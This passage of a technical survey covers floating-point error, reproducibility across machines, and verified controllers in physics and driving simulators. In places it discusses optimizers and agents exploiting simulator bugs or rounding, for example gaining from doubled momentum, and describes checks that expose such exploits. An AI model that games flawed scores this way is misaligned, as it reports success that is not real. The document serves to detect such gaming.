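A search for failures in a simulator may find many that have nothing to do with rounding. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) tested four physics engines, Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble, which also calculate derivatives that a learning program can use to improve its actions. PHYFU runs each engine from two slightly different starting states and uses the derivatives to adjust one of them until both runs should end in the same state. If they do not, the derivatives are probably wrong. If they do but the starting states still clearly differ, the simulation itself is probably wrong, because without friction or chaos each final state should have only one starting state.

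Of 80,000 tests, 5,932 failed. Xiao and colleagues consider 341 of these possible false alarms. With the developers' help, they had traced seven bugs by the time of publication, and they describe four:

- Taichi's compiler produced wrong code for the derivatives.
- Nimble applied each impulse twice when several objects collided at once.
- Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step.
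- Warp reused stored GPU programs in a way that set some derivatives to zero.

None of the four is a rounding error, and the paper does not describe the other three. The Nimble bug doubles the total momentum, which would help an agent rewarded for speed. PHYFU detects rounding errors poorly, though, because its authors tuned its thresholds by hand to suppress false alarms, so it would probably miss small numerical differences.

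### Rounding at random

One way to check a suspicious number is to repeat the calculation with different rounding. The simplest version, called CESTAC, randomly rounds each inexact result up or down to the nearest floating-point number on that side, with equal probability, and leaves exact results unchanged. If a result has lost most of its digits to cancellation, these small changes will alter it visibly.

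Monte Carlo arithmetic is a more flexible version that adds a small random number to the inputs of each operation, to its result, or to both. *Verificarlo* (2015) describes a tool that lets the user choose the size of this noise and so imitate a lower precision.

Three tools are in common use:

| Tool | Where it changes the arithmetic | How it repeats the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| CADNA | Special number types in the source code | Three values side by side |
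| Verificarlo | During compilation | Separate runs |
| Verrou | In the finished program as it runs | Separate runs |

CADNA needs about four times the memory and ten times the running time, according to *Can we avoid rounding-error estimation in HPC codes* (2020). Verrou needs no access to the source code, but it makes parallel threads run one after another, according to *Fuzzy PyTorch* (2026), which brings random rounding to neural networks.

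The number of reliable digits follows from the spread of the results. If μ is their average and σ their standard deviation, the usual estimate for Monte Carlo arithmetic is

reliable decimal digits ≈ log₁₀(|μ|/σ)

CADNA estimates how close the average of its three values is to the true value. It divides |μ| by 4.303σ/√3 instead of σ to account for the small sample at a 95% confidence level. *Fast rounding error estimation for compute-intensive operations using standard floating-point arithmetic* (2021) shows three results that begin 3.14135, 3.14369 and 3.14258. Their standard deviation is about 0.00117, so the formula gives 3.0 significant digits. Ordinary arithmetic prints 3.14237654356891 without indicating that most of those digits are meaningless.

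Sohier, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Arithmetic*, checked such estimates on two linear equations whose exact solution is 2 and −2. The float64 program returned 1.9999999958 for the first value, which is correct to 28.8 binary digits. From 10,000 runs of Monte Carlo arithmetic, the first formula gave 28.5 digits, close to the correct figure, while CADNA's gave 34.2. With that many runs, CADNA's formula estimates the accuracy of their average, not of the single result an ordinary program prints. Even the average was correct to only 31.0 digits, because the random results were not centred exactly on 2. With three runs, as CADNA uses, its formula gave 27.5 digits, a more conservative estimate.

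### A structural simulation under Verrou

Static tools cannot handle a program like code_aster, which simulates stresses, vibrations and heat in structures and has about 1.2 million lines of code. Its developers wanted to know why the same test could give different results on different computers. *Numerical quality*, a set of slides on the project, describes running Verrou on 72 test cases, some known to be unstable and others believed to be stable. Each case ran once with normal rounding and three times with random rounding. In the test ssls108i, all four runs passed, and the random runs agreed to 10 or 11 decimal digits in the values listed.

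Verrou can also help find the cause of a disagreement. Sohier and colleagues explain that it repeatedly turns random rounding on for some parts of the program and off for others, until it finds the largest part it can perturb without spoiling the result. The remaining functions or lines are the likely source. Verrou also compares which lines each run executed, since a difference often means that rounding made the program take a different branch.

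### A second calculation in higher precision

Shadow execution keeps a more precise copy of each number alongside the ordinary one. *Finding Root Causes of Floating Point Error with Herbgrind* (2017) introduced a tool that does this for compiled programs and traces wrong outputs to the operations responsible. *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging* describes a newer tool, Explanifloat, which stores each precise copy as a pair of float64 numbers. It combines these copies with condition numbers, and warns about a large condition number only if the operand already contains an error.

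Re-running a calculation at higher precision still involves rounding, and *Running error bounds in finite element kernels* (2026) warns that the re-run can suffer from the same instability as the original. The paper instead calculates an error estimate along with each value, which slowed most of its tests by a factor of 3.5 or less.

More precision can make a correct program wrong. Zou and colleagues describe a function from a standard C library that rounds a float64 number x to a whole number by calculating (x + n) − n with n = 6,755,399,441,055,744. This works like Murphy's x + 128 − 128, but with steps of 1. In a more precise format, the addition keeps the fraction and the function returns x unchanged. Random rounding also breaks the function, because it can turn 2.1 into 3.

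In other cases, the result is inaccurate but re-running the calculation with more precision does not change it. If a program calculates a sine from the first four terms of an infinite series, extra digits do not supply the missing terms, so both runs give the same slightly wrong answer.

### Rump's polynomial: three precisions agree and are wrong

In the 1980s, the mathematician Siegfried Rump constructed a polynomial on which several precisions agree on an answer with the wrong sign. One arrangement of it that has this effect on current machines is

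f = (333.75 − a²)b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b)

with a = 77,617 and b = 33,096. Float32 gives about 1.172604, float64 gives 1.17260394005318, and the 128-bit format of IEEE 754 agrees with both to all the digits they have. The correct answer is −0.82739605994682.

Rump chose the two numbers so that a² = 5.5b² + 1. Substituting this into the formula cancels everything before the last term except −2, so the exact result is a/(2b) − 2. The largest terms are about 7.9 × 10³⁶. To keep the 2 while adding numbers of that size, a format needs at least 122 significant binary digits, but the 128-bit format has 113. In all three formats, the large terms cancel to exactly 0 and the program returns a/(2b). A 128-bit reference, which S3FP used for several of its test programs, would therefore match the wrong float64 result.

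Random rounding works much better here. Near 7.9 × 10³⁶, float64 numbers are about 1.2 × 10²¹ apart, so rounding one large term the other way usually leaves an enormous remainder. If the program calculates b⁶ as b⁴ × b² and b⁸ as b⁴ × b⁴, the large terms cancel completely in only a quarter of the runs. Three random runs would all return 1.1726 about once in 64 attempts, and a few more runs would make such agreement very unlikely.

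### Muller's recurrence: every run ends at 100

Jean-Michel Muller's recurrence is harder to catch. It starts with u₀ = 2 and u₁ = −4, and calculates each new value from the previous two:

uₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/uₙ + 3000/(uₙuₙ₋₁)

In exact arithmetic, the values approach 6. In floating point, they move towards 6 for a while and then go to 100:

| n | Exact value | Float64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.27 | 6.27 |
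| 15 | 6.09 | 6.17 |
| 16 | 6.08 | 7.24 |
| 17 | 6.06 | 22.06 |
| 20 | 6.04 | 99.90 |

The general solution explains why. For suitable constants α, β and γ,

uₙ = (α100ⁿ⁺¹ + β6ⁿ⁺¹ + γ5ⁿ⁺¹) / (α100ⁿ + β6ⁿ + γ5ⁿ)

The starting values 2 and −4 correspond to α = 0, β = −3 and γ = 4, so the powers of 6 would eventually dominate in exact arithmetic. The first rounding error has the same effect as making α slightly different from zero. The powers of 100 then grow almost 17 times faster per step than the powers of 6, and soon dominate instead.

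Higher precision only delays the move from 6 to 100. The 128-bit format stays near 6 for about twice as many steps as float64, but after 100 steps float32, float64 and the 128-bit format all return 100. Random rounding also gives 100, to every digit in every run, because errors near 100 shrink by a factor of about 17 at each step. Someone who compares only the final values will wrongly conclude that the result is reliable to full precision.

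The runs differ in the middle, around the 17th step, where some may still be near 6 while others are already approaching 100. CADNA can detect this because it compares its three values after every operation. With Verrou or Verificarlo, the user has to save intermediate values and compare those too.

### What agreement between runs proves

If a program always gives the same result under normal rounding but different results under random rounding, its result depends on how the machine rounds. This dependence may be intentional, as in the C library's rounding trick.

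Agreement is weaker evidence. Sohier and colleagues show how many runs it takes to make a statistical claim without assuming a particular distribution. If n random runs all agree with a reference value to k binary digits, one can say with confidence 1 − α that a proportion p of all such runs would do so, provided that

n ≥ ln α / ln p

For 95% confidence, this takes 29 runs for a proportion of 90% and 299 for a proportion of 99%. But the guarantee covers only what other random runs would give, not whether they are close to the exact answer. Muller's recurrence would pass with any number of runs, even though its computed answer is wrong. The manual for EDF's *Verrou* discusses a sum whose first 14 digits never changed between runs, and rightly calls those digits only "probably reliable".

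The claim also covers only one input. This is a serious limitation when testing a simulator in general, but a much less serious one after an optimization, where a single solution often matters most.

### Re-scoring an optimizer's best solution

There seem to be no published trials of these tools on optimized solutions, but the procedure is simple. The tester stores the best solution bit for bit, fixes any random seeds, and scores the solution again in the original program to check that the score repeats. The tester then scores it about 30 times with random rounding and once or twice in higher precision. If the score changes by more than the solution's lead over the next best candidate, the lead may be due to rounding, and the tester should trace the calculation before accepting the solution.

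The false peak of (1 − cos x)/x² is a good test. At x = 1.06 × 10⁻⁸, float64 gives 0.988. With random rounding, the cosine becomes either 1 or the next number below it, so the score switches between 0 and 0.988. Three runs would all give the same score a quarter of the time, but 30 runs almost never would. In higher precision, the score drops to 0.5.

A small drop in score is normal when a solution is re-run with different rounding, even if the solution is sound. The optimizer picked the highest of perhaps millions of scores, so rounding errors are more likely to have raised the winning score than lowered it. The new rounding errors don't have this bias.

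In simulations with contacts, tiny differences can make motions diverge even when the simulator is working properly, so several ordinary solutions should go through the same test for comparison. If their scores vary by 2% and the winner's falls by 60%, the winner is suspect. A controller that reacts to the robot's position can often recover from small differences, but a fixed list of actions may fail even if it exploits no error.

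Applied to some of the earlier cases, the two tests would probably give these results:

| Case | Random rounding | Higher precision |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy's grad1 network | Large change | Accuracy falls to about that of the merged network |
| Foerster's network near the smallest normal number | Little change | The threshold disappears, leaving a linear network |
| Feldt's brake programs, if the fault was a NaN | Still a perfect score | Still a perfect score |
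| Sims's twitching creatures | Still fast | Still fast |

Foerster's network shows why both tests are worth running. Random rounding leaves flush to zero in place, so it can miss the effect. Re-running the calculation in float64 can reveal it, because numbers too small for float32 are normal numbers in float64.

Neither test would expose the last two cases. An expression such as 0/0 gives NaN under any rounding mode and at any precision, so the simulator's checks would fail the same way every time. The re-scoring program therefore has to check for NaN and infinity separately, both inside the simulation and in the final score. Scoring Sims's creatures again with a shorter time step would catch them.

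## Replaying a simulated run on another machine

Re-scoring an optimizer's best solution is informative only if the same inputs normally give the same score. This is not guaranteed even on one computer. On a second computer, the same program and actions can produce a different trajectory, often starting with a difference in the last digit of one number.

### Where two machines first disagree

Rounding alone does not make a run unrepeatable. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that hardware that follows IEEE 754 makes the same rounding error every time it performs the same operation on the same numbers. Two runs part only when the machines perform different operations, or the same ones in a different order. This can happen in several ways:

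- Fused multiply-add. Many processors can compute a + b × c in one instruction, rounding once instead of twice, and the compiler decides when to use it. Take √(x² − y²) in float64 with x = y = 1 + 3 × 2⁻²⁸. Without the instruction, the result is 0. If the compiler fuses the first product, the difference is −9.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the root is NaN. If it fuses the second, the difference is positive and the root is about 9.9 × 10⁻⁹.
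- Compiler reordering. Options for faster math let a compiler regroup sums, which changes results because floating-point addition is not associative. They also let it replace division by 10 with multiplication by 0.1, which turns 3/10 from 0.3 into 0.30000000000000004.
- Extended-precision registers. Older PC processors calculated in registers with 64 significant binary digits and a far wider range than float64. The product 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ overflows in float64, so dividing it by 10²⁰⁰ gives infinity. In the wide registers the product fits, and the answer is 10²⁰⁰. An overflow exploit could therefore work on one machine and not on the other.
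- Library functions. In a post for Box2D (2024), a two-dimensional physics engine, its author Erin Catto reports that sine and cosine agreed on every platform he tried, but the arctangent function did not. If two libraries return neighbouring float32 numbers for an angle between 1 and 2 radians, the tip of a one-metre robot arm moves by about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.
- Parallel sums. Threads on a graphics processor may add their numbers to a shared total in whatever order they finish. If three threads add 16,777,216, −16,777,216 and 1 in float32, the total is 0 in two of the six possible orders and 1 in the other four.

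The number format can also differ between machines. According to MuJoCo Playground, a collection of robot-training tasks, Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series cards multiply matrices in a format called TF32 by default when a program uses the JAX library. TF32 has only 11 significant binary digits, so it rounds 1.0004 to 1. Older cards use full float32, so the same training script can behave differently on them. Updating the simulator has a smaller effect. According to Gymnasium, MuJoCo's exact behaviour changes slightly between versions because the order of operations changes.

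### From the last digit to a different outcome

Suppose two runs differ by 10⁻¹⁶ metres and the difference grows by a factor of e, about 2.718, every second. After t seconds it is 10⁻¹⁶ × eᵗ, which reaches 1 metre when

t = 16 × ln 10 ≈ 36.8 seconds

More precision delays the divergence but does not prevent it. Each extra decimal digit adds 2.3 seconds. Starting from a float32 error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, the runs are a metre apart after 17 seconds. With the 128-bit format, this would take about 78 seconds.

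How fast small differences grow depends on the system. Friction or a good controller can shrink them, and a swinging block on a spring hardly enlarges them. But according to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, many physical systems enlarge them exponentially. The starting guess that MuJoCo's solver carries over from the previous step has a negligible effect on the physics of any single step, but it can be enough to make two runs diverge.

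A collision can make two nearly identical runs diverge suddenly. A robot might clear the corner of a box by 10⁻¹⁶ metres in one run, but overlap it by 10⁻¹⁶ metres in the other, hit the front of the box and stop. If the robot was moving at one metre per second, its positions in the two runs are a metre apart one second later.

The timing of a contact can also jump by a full time step. By default, MuJoCo activates a contact when the distance between two surfaces falls below a set margin. A foot that falls at 5 metres per second moves 5 cm in a time step of 0.01 seconds. If the foot is just inside the margin on one machine and just outside it on another, the contact force starts one step earlier on the first. MuJoCo's optional sleep feature adds another threshold by freezing objects that have stayed below a certain speed for several steps. An object near that speed may stop in one run and keep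 moving slowly in the other.

### The same driving scene, a thousand times

Chance and colleagues asked whether a game engine could repeat a run on a single computer. They used CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, because developers test self-driving software in it and need to reproduce a failed test to find the cause.

The researchers simulated a T-junction with cars and pedestrians on fixed routes. Six tests covered different combinations of cars and pedestrians, with and without collisions. They fixed the physics step at 0.05 seconds, ran each test 1,000 times and logged every position each tenth of a second. They also ran other programs alongside to load the processor and graphics card to as much as 95%. For each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of each car's or pedestrian's position across the repeats and reported the largest. They considered a standard deviation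 of up to 1 cm acceptable.

| Scene | Largest deviation | Same, before any collision and at up to 75% load |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ cm | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ cm |

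When a car hit a pedestrian, the car's path varied widely between runs from that moment on. About five seconds later, the path of a second car that had touched nothing began to vary too. Load mattered even without a collision, since both collision-free scenes with cars exceeded the limit only when load was above 75%. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the effect of load but did not remove it, which suggests that the operating system's task scheduling was only part of the cause. Unreal's settings for more deterministic behaviour had made no significant difference in earlier trials.

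A standard deviation can hide rare failures. In a preliminary trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. Three runs off by exactly 10 cm would give a standard deviation of only 0.55 cm, which is under the 1 cm limit. The largest difference between any two runs would be a safer measure.

Chance and colleagues recommend ending a test at the first collision. That works for testing whether a car avoids pedestrians, but not for finding simulator exploits, because many of them depend on contact.

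CARLA had the same weakness five years later. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes five runs of one scenario with the same random seed, two of them started by identical commands. The runs matched exactly until a collision, and then each ended in one of two ways, with a driving score of either 53.7 or 32.2 out of 100.

Some simulations vary between runs for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated a simulated drive 30 times with identical settings and got varying results. The paper attributes the variation to the car's control solver and to ROS 2, a framework in which separate programs exchange messages. A late message changes the information available to the controller. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists image processing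 and the varying running time of neural-network controllers as causes. Replaying a run of such a system requires the arrival time of every message as well as the starting state.

### How Box2D came to match across platforms

Many game developers believed that a physics engine could give identical results on different processors only if it used fixed-point numbers. Catto showed that floating point was enough for Box2D. Modern processors round basic arithmetic and square roots identically, so he had to deal only with the remaining differences:

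- He avoided the compiler option for faster math, which had brought no significant speed gain in his tests with Microsoft's compiler and had noticeably reduced accuracy.
- He turned off fused multiply-add, which takes one compiler setting.
- He wrote his own approximate sine, cosine and arctangent. They are less accurate than the usual library versions, but accurate enough for Box2D.

Making multithreaded runs repeatable took more work. When several threads look for contacts at once, the order in which they add them to the list depends on how fast each processor core runs, and the solver's result depends on that order. Locks don't fix this, because they keep two threads from writing to the same place at the same time but don't control which goes first. Catto had each thread mark its contacts in its own array of bits. Merging the arrays gives the same order regardless of the threads' timing,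 without slow sorting.

Catto reports that determinism caused no noticeable loss of speed, though he had designed the engine with it in mind, and adding it to an existing engine could slow that engine more. A code change or a new compiler version can still make results differ between machines, so every proposed change to Box2D has to pass a test with falling hinged bodies, on three compilers and two processor families. When Catto wrote, all bodies had to come to rest at step 310, and a hash (a short number calculated from their final positions and rotations) had to be 0x5e70e5fe. The test covers only the features in that scene, so it could miss a difference elsewhere.

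The match made a compact recording format possible. According to a later Box2D post (2026), a recording contains one full copy of the starting state, followed by every call the game made to the engine and its arguments. It also contains a hash of positions and velocities for each step, which can be used to find the step where a replay departs from the original. Without determinism, Catto would have had to save the state at every step, and a replay might not have reproduced the bug he was looking for.

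### What robot simulators promise

The standard version of MuJoCo runs on a CPU, and its simulations are deterministic, according to its documentation. To resume a run partway and get identical steps, a user has to restore the controls, any outside forces and the solver's starting guess, as well as the positions and velocities.

Guarantees of repeatability are weaker on graphics processors, where much robot training now takes place. According to MuJoCo's documentation, MuJoCo Warp, its version for Nvidia cards, is not deterministic on them because threads add to shared totals in varying order. The same code gives repeatable results on an ordinary processor. MuJoCo Warp also uses float32 where the standard version uses float64, so their results will not match.

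*Determinism support 1/N*, by the volunteer mar-yan24, proposed in April 2026 to sort Warp's contacts into a fixed order. Sorting made the contact list identical in every run but slowed simulation by 5% to 18% on a laptop. Accelerations and positions could still differ between runs, because the solver's sums also need a fixed order.

Isaac Lab guarantees identical results for rigid bodies and jointed robots on the same hardware and software version. Results may vary between hardware configurations, and there is no guarantee for cloth or soft bodies. *Beyond Infraction Scores* found that Isaac Sim, the simulator Isaac Lab runs on, reproduced results to the last bit on one type of graphics card. The paper did not pool results from different versions. Rapier's *Determinism* gives the strongest guarantee, that the physics engine's web browser version produces the same results on different processors,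 operating systems and browsers if the engine version and starting conditions are the same.

When two versions of a simulator give very different results, rounding may not be the main reason. Balint-H (2024) trained a simulated humanoid to run in MJX, MuJoCo's version for the JAX library, then tested it in standard MuJoCo. Over 20 runs, the average reward fell from 4,568 to 1,476. In MJX, 19 of the runs lasted the full 500 decisions, compared with 4 in standard MuJoCo. One cause was that MJX's solver stopped before converging. The humanoid had learned to run under slightly different physics, which a bit-for-bit replay in MJX would not have revealed.

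### When the policy is a neural network

Even with a repeatable simulator, a run may not replay exactly if the agent's decisions vary. Large language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even when the software always picks the highest-scoring word. Willison (2025) quotes research from Thinking Machines Lab that rejects the common explanation that this happens mainly because GPU threads finish in random order. A typical run of a language model contains no sums whose order depends on when threads finish.

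The lab found that the cause was batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with demand. The software may split a long sum differently when the batch size changes, which can change the last digits of the result. If two words have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

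The remedy is to use the same order of addition for every batch size. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs before this change and all matched after it, but speed fell by about 34%. Morph sells code-editing models and does not explain how the slowdown was measured, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Robot controllers can have the same problem. During training, one network often controls thousands of simulated robots as a single batch. Someone who later replays one robot's episode runs the network with a batch of one, which may change the order in which it adds numbers. Recording the actions avoids this, because the replay doesn't need the network.

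### Identical bits, stored states or nearby runs

Bitwise determinism requires the least storage, because a starting state and a list of actions are enough to reproduce the run. A hash at each step confirms that the replay matches the original. This method suits debugging, because a developer can stop the replay anywhere and inspect every force. But the replay depends on one version of the program and its compiler settings, and it may stop working after an update.

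Storing every state removes that dependence. The cheetah in MuJoCo has 9 positions and 9 velocities, so the 5,000 physics steps of an episode take 720 kilobytes in float64. That is easy to store for one winning run, but 4,096 robots trained in parallel would produce about 3 gigabytes per episode.

A checker can then test each step separately by loading the stored state and controls, calculating the next state on another machine, and comparing the result with the stored one. At the growth rate above, an error grows by only 1% in a step of 0.01 seconds, so the two results should agree almost to the last digit. Steps where a contact switches on or off are exceptions and need a closer look. The comparison still needs a tolerance, and the permitted errors can add up over 5,000 steps, especially if the system enlarges them.

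Both methods concern one trajectory. The alternative is to check a tube, which is the set of all trajectories that stay close to the original. If the robot reaches its goal in all of them, it does not matter which one another computer produces. Kellison and Appel's proof about the block on a spring takes this approach, and its tube stays narrow because the spring hardly enlarges errors. In the example where errors grow by a factor of e per second, a tube would be a metre wide after 37 seconds, and it could split in two at the first contact.

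When no proof is available, a tester can run a sample of nearby trajectories, with slightly different starting states or random rounding. *Beyond Infraction Scores* similarly treats each CARLA run as one draw from many possible outcomes, so the simulator's variation widens the margin of error. TorchSim's *Reproducibility* notes that averages over many states often matter more in molecular simulation than repeating one path exactly. Sampling shows whether success depends on tiny numerical differences, though it can miss a rare failure.

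### Exploits that replay perfectly

An identical replay proves that the program produced the trajectory, but not that the trajectory is physically possible. Feldt's brake programs would have scored perfectly in every replay. Investigators can use repeatable runs to trace such faults, but they still have to check the result against the physics.

Determinism can make some exploits easier to find. When a small weight is balanced on top of a light one-metre rod, a small error near the upright position grows by a factor of e about every 0.32 seconds, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ topples the rod after about 12 seconds. In a deterministic simulator, a planner with access to each simulated state can build a fixed list of pushes that balances the rod for a minute, because the rounding errors are the same every time. On a machine that rounds one operation differently, the same pushes would soon let the rod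 fall. If the simulator had varied slightly between runs during the search, the list would have scored badly, and the planner would have had to find a controller that reacts to the rod's angle.

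## From a proof about real numbers to a program that runs

The fixed list of pushes for balancing a rod leaves no margin for error. A proof about the real-number model can also cover the program if it does leave a margin. Suppose the model keeps some safety quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, at or above m, and the quantity in the floating-point run never differs from the model's by more than d. The run then keeps the quantity at or above m − d, so it is safe whenever m is at least d. This argument needs reliable values for m and d, and an optimizer can make both unreliable.

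### A car that brakes for a wall

A simulated car travelling at v = 20 metres per second that brakes at b = 5 metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking 42 metres from a wall, it stops 2 metres short of the wall in the model. A proof that the program's position is always within 1 mm of the model's would guarantee that the car in the program stops at least 1.999 metres from the wall.

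A planner rewarded for arriving early will use up the 2 metres. If the proof only rules out a gap below zero, the best plan brakes as late as the model allows and might leave a gap of 0.4 mm. With an error of up to 1 mm, the car could end up 0.6 mm inside the wall when the program runs. To prevent this, the proof has to guarantee a gap of at least 1 mm for every plan the planner may choose.

The 1 mm bound, like the results of the error-bounding tools, also holds only for a stated range of inputs, and the planner may leave that range. If the bound assumes float32 positions within 1 km of the origin and the planner picks a road 100 km away, storing a single position can cause an error of 3.9 mm. In systems that enlarge errors exponentially, d also grows larger than any useful margin during a long run. A controller that remeasures the distance every cycle avoids much of this problem, because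 the proof can treat each cycle separately.

If the program overflows, no useful d exists. Suppose the controller uses signed 32-bit integers and millimetres, and squares the speed before dividing. The square fits only at speeds up to about 46.3 metres per second. At 50 metres per second, it wraps around to −1,794,967,296, and the computed stopping distance is −179 metres instead of 250. A controller that brakes when the remaining distance falls to the stopping distance would never brake. A NaN also breaks the argument, because it is not within any distance of the correct value. The proof therefore has to rule out overflow and NaNs separately.

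### VeriPhy: from a robot model to machine code

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) connected a proof about a moving robot to the machine code that controls it. The model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete control decisions. The robot is at distance x from an obstacle, its top speed is V, and at most time T passes between decisions. At each decision, the controller may choose any speed from 0 to V if x ≥ TV, and otherwise it must stop the robot.

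On their robot, V was 25 cm per second and T was 0.22 seconds, so TV was 5.5 cm. A robot that drives at full speed from exactly that distance reaches the obstacle just as the next decision is due. The model therefore has a margin of zero. The chain of proofs has four steps:

1. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proves that x never falls below 0, however long the robot runs. The proof uses the condition x ≥ v(T − t), where v is the current speed and t is the time since the last decision. In other words, the robot always has enough room for the rest of the cycle.
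2. A tool called ModelPlex derives checks that run alongside an unverified controller. One check accepts a proposed speed only if it is 0, or if it is between 0 and V and x ≥ TV. If the check fails, a fallback stops the robot. A second check tests whether the next sensor reading is consistent with the condition from step 1. KeYmaera X proves that the combination is safe, still in exact arithmetic.
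3. The program calculates the checks in interval arithmetic with 32-bit integers, not floating-point numbers. Results that are too large become a reserved value for infinity instead of wrapping around. A comparison can come out true, false or unknown. For example, if x is between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, it is unknown whether x is at least 5.5 cm. A proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL shows that any comparison the intervals make true is also true for the real numbers inside them.
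4. A proof in HOL4, another proof assistant, shows that a program in the language CakeML carries out these checks correctly. CakeML's compiler has its own correctness proof, which extends the result to the machine code.

The program treats "unknown" as a failed check, so uncertainty about a speed makes the robot stop. Using intervals has the effect of calculating d while the program runs and adding it to the test, so a model with no margin can still lead to a safe program.

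For this robot, the main test needs no rounding. The program stores speed in millimetres per second, time in milliseconds and distance in micrometres, so TV is exactly 250 × 220 = 55,000 micrometres. The largest distance in the experiments, 75 cm, takes up only 20 of the 32 bits.

### Sensors, brakes and the robot tests

The proof guarantees that the robot stays safe as long as the program reports no violation and does not run out of memory. It assumes that the sensors report the exact distance and that the motors carry out the program's commands. The real laser sensor could be off by 3 cm, or 30,000 of the program's distance steps. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could represent this uncertainty, but their program enters each reading as a single exact value.

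In the model, the robot also stops instantly, while the real one needed about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed. The researchers accounted for this by building the stopping distance into the sensor reading. If an obstacle moves towards the robot, the second check can detect that the model no longer applies, but the proof does not guarantee that stopping will prevent a collision.

The proof also does not cover some of the software, including the solver for real arithmetic, a hand-written parser and the code that protects the program's memory from the unverified controller.

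In the tests, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 cm per second. A correct controller did not trigger the fallback. A faulty one jumped to full speed near the obstacle, and the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 cm from it. In simulation, the checks also detected hostile obstacles and large sensor disturbances. These tests show the checks are fast enough and do not stop the robot unnecessarily early, but they do not measure how often real sensors would break the proof's assumptions.

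### When stopping is not exact

A robot that can only drive forwards or stop needs a stop command that sets its speed to exactly zero. If the command produces 0.001 cm per second instead, the robot creeps forward 1 cm every 1,000 seconds and eventually hits the wall. Braking earlier only delays the collision. VeriPhy's program sets the fallback speed to exactly zero, so rounding cannot cause the problem, but an imprecise motor could. A neural network that calculates the speed may also return a number slightly above zero.

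*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) treats floating-point errors as an opponent's moves in a game. The controller picks an action, the opponent changes it by up to a fixed amount, and the controller must have a choice that stays safe whatever the opponent does. According to WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, follow-up work on VeriPhy also used games to make verified execution more robust.

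The robot passes this test if it can reverse. In one example, it sets its speed once per second to 9.5 − 100/(x + 10), where x is its measured distance from the wall, so at the wall it backs away at 0.5. If the sensor reads 0.25 too high there, the speed becomes about −0.256. A further speed error of 0.25 brings it to about −0.006, so the robot still backs away. Teuber and colleagues proved that the robot stays safe with these errors for distances from 0 to 100, however long it runs.

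The rounding error of a 32-bit version was at most 5.37 × 10⁻⁶, far below the permitted 0.25. This margin allowed the numbers to be reduced to at most 17 bits, which cut the calculation from 68 machine cycles to 30.

They found the same weakness in a published proof about cruise control. Its rule allowed any acceleration as long as full braking could still prevent a crash, which assumes that the brakes deliver exactly their full force. After they revised the rule, they verified a neural network with more than 12,000 parameters. Allowing for errors increased the verification time from about 2 minutes to 9.3 minutes.

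The goal of such a proof is often the most permissive safe rule, because that rule restricts the controller least. Choosing it can reduce m to zero before any optimizer runs.

### Tools that round outward and tools that do not

VeriPhy checks one decision at a time. Reachability tools instead calculate a set that should contain every state a system can reach within a given time, and then test whether the set touches anything unsafe. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compare five tools for hybrid and continuous systems, four of which handle their own rounding or avoid it:

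| Tool | Treatment of its own rounding |
|---|---|
| Ariadne | Controls the rounding of every operation |
| DynIbex | Bounds both rounding and time-step errors |
| JuliaReach | Encloses each time step with intervals |
| KeYmaera X | Reasons with symbols |
| CORA | Not mentioned in the comparison |

The 2016 manual for CORA warns that the software's interval arithmetic ignores errors from finite machine precision. The sets CORA computes can therefore be slightly too small. This would hardly matter for a car that passes an obstacle with a metre to spare, but it could matter for a plan that an optimizer has pushed to the edge of the permitted region.

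Outward rounding need not be slow. In a benchmark that checks a car's planned path, CORA took 150 seconds, JuliaReach 168 and DynIbex 357, although the three tools also use different methods. When symbolic proof works, it can be faster as well as exact. In a chemical reaction where three concentrations always add up to the same total, the four numerical tools left an uncertainty of up to 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ in the total, while KeYmaera X proved in half a second that the total never changes. KeYmaera X was not included in another benchmark, on coupled oscillators.

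The solver dReal takes a set of conditions and a chosen tolerance, δ. It reports either that the conditions have no solution or that they have one when loosened by δ. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) sets out the theory it is based on.

For the braking car, the solver could check whether any permitted plan leaves a gap below 0, with δ set to 1 mm. If the smallest possible gap is 2 metres, the solver must return "no solution". If the smallest gap is 0.4 mm, either answer is correct, because a plan with a gap below 1 mm exists. If a plan hits the wall, the solver cannot return "no solution", so that answer is reliable when it appears. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces a proof of "no solution" that another program can check.

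Sound rounding in a tool accounts for rounding errors in the tool's own calculation, but not in the controller's. To cover a controller whose error is at most 1 mm, one has to use dReal to check for gaps below 1 mm instead of below 0.

### Proofs about the floating-point code itself

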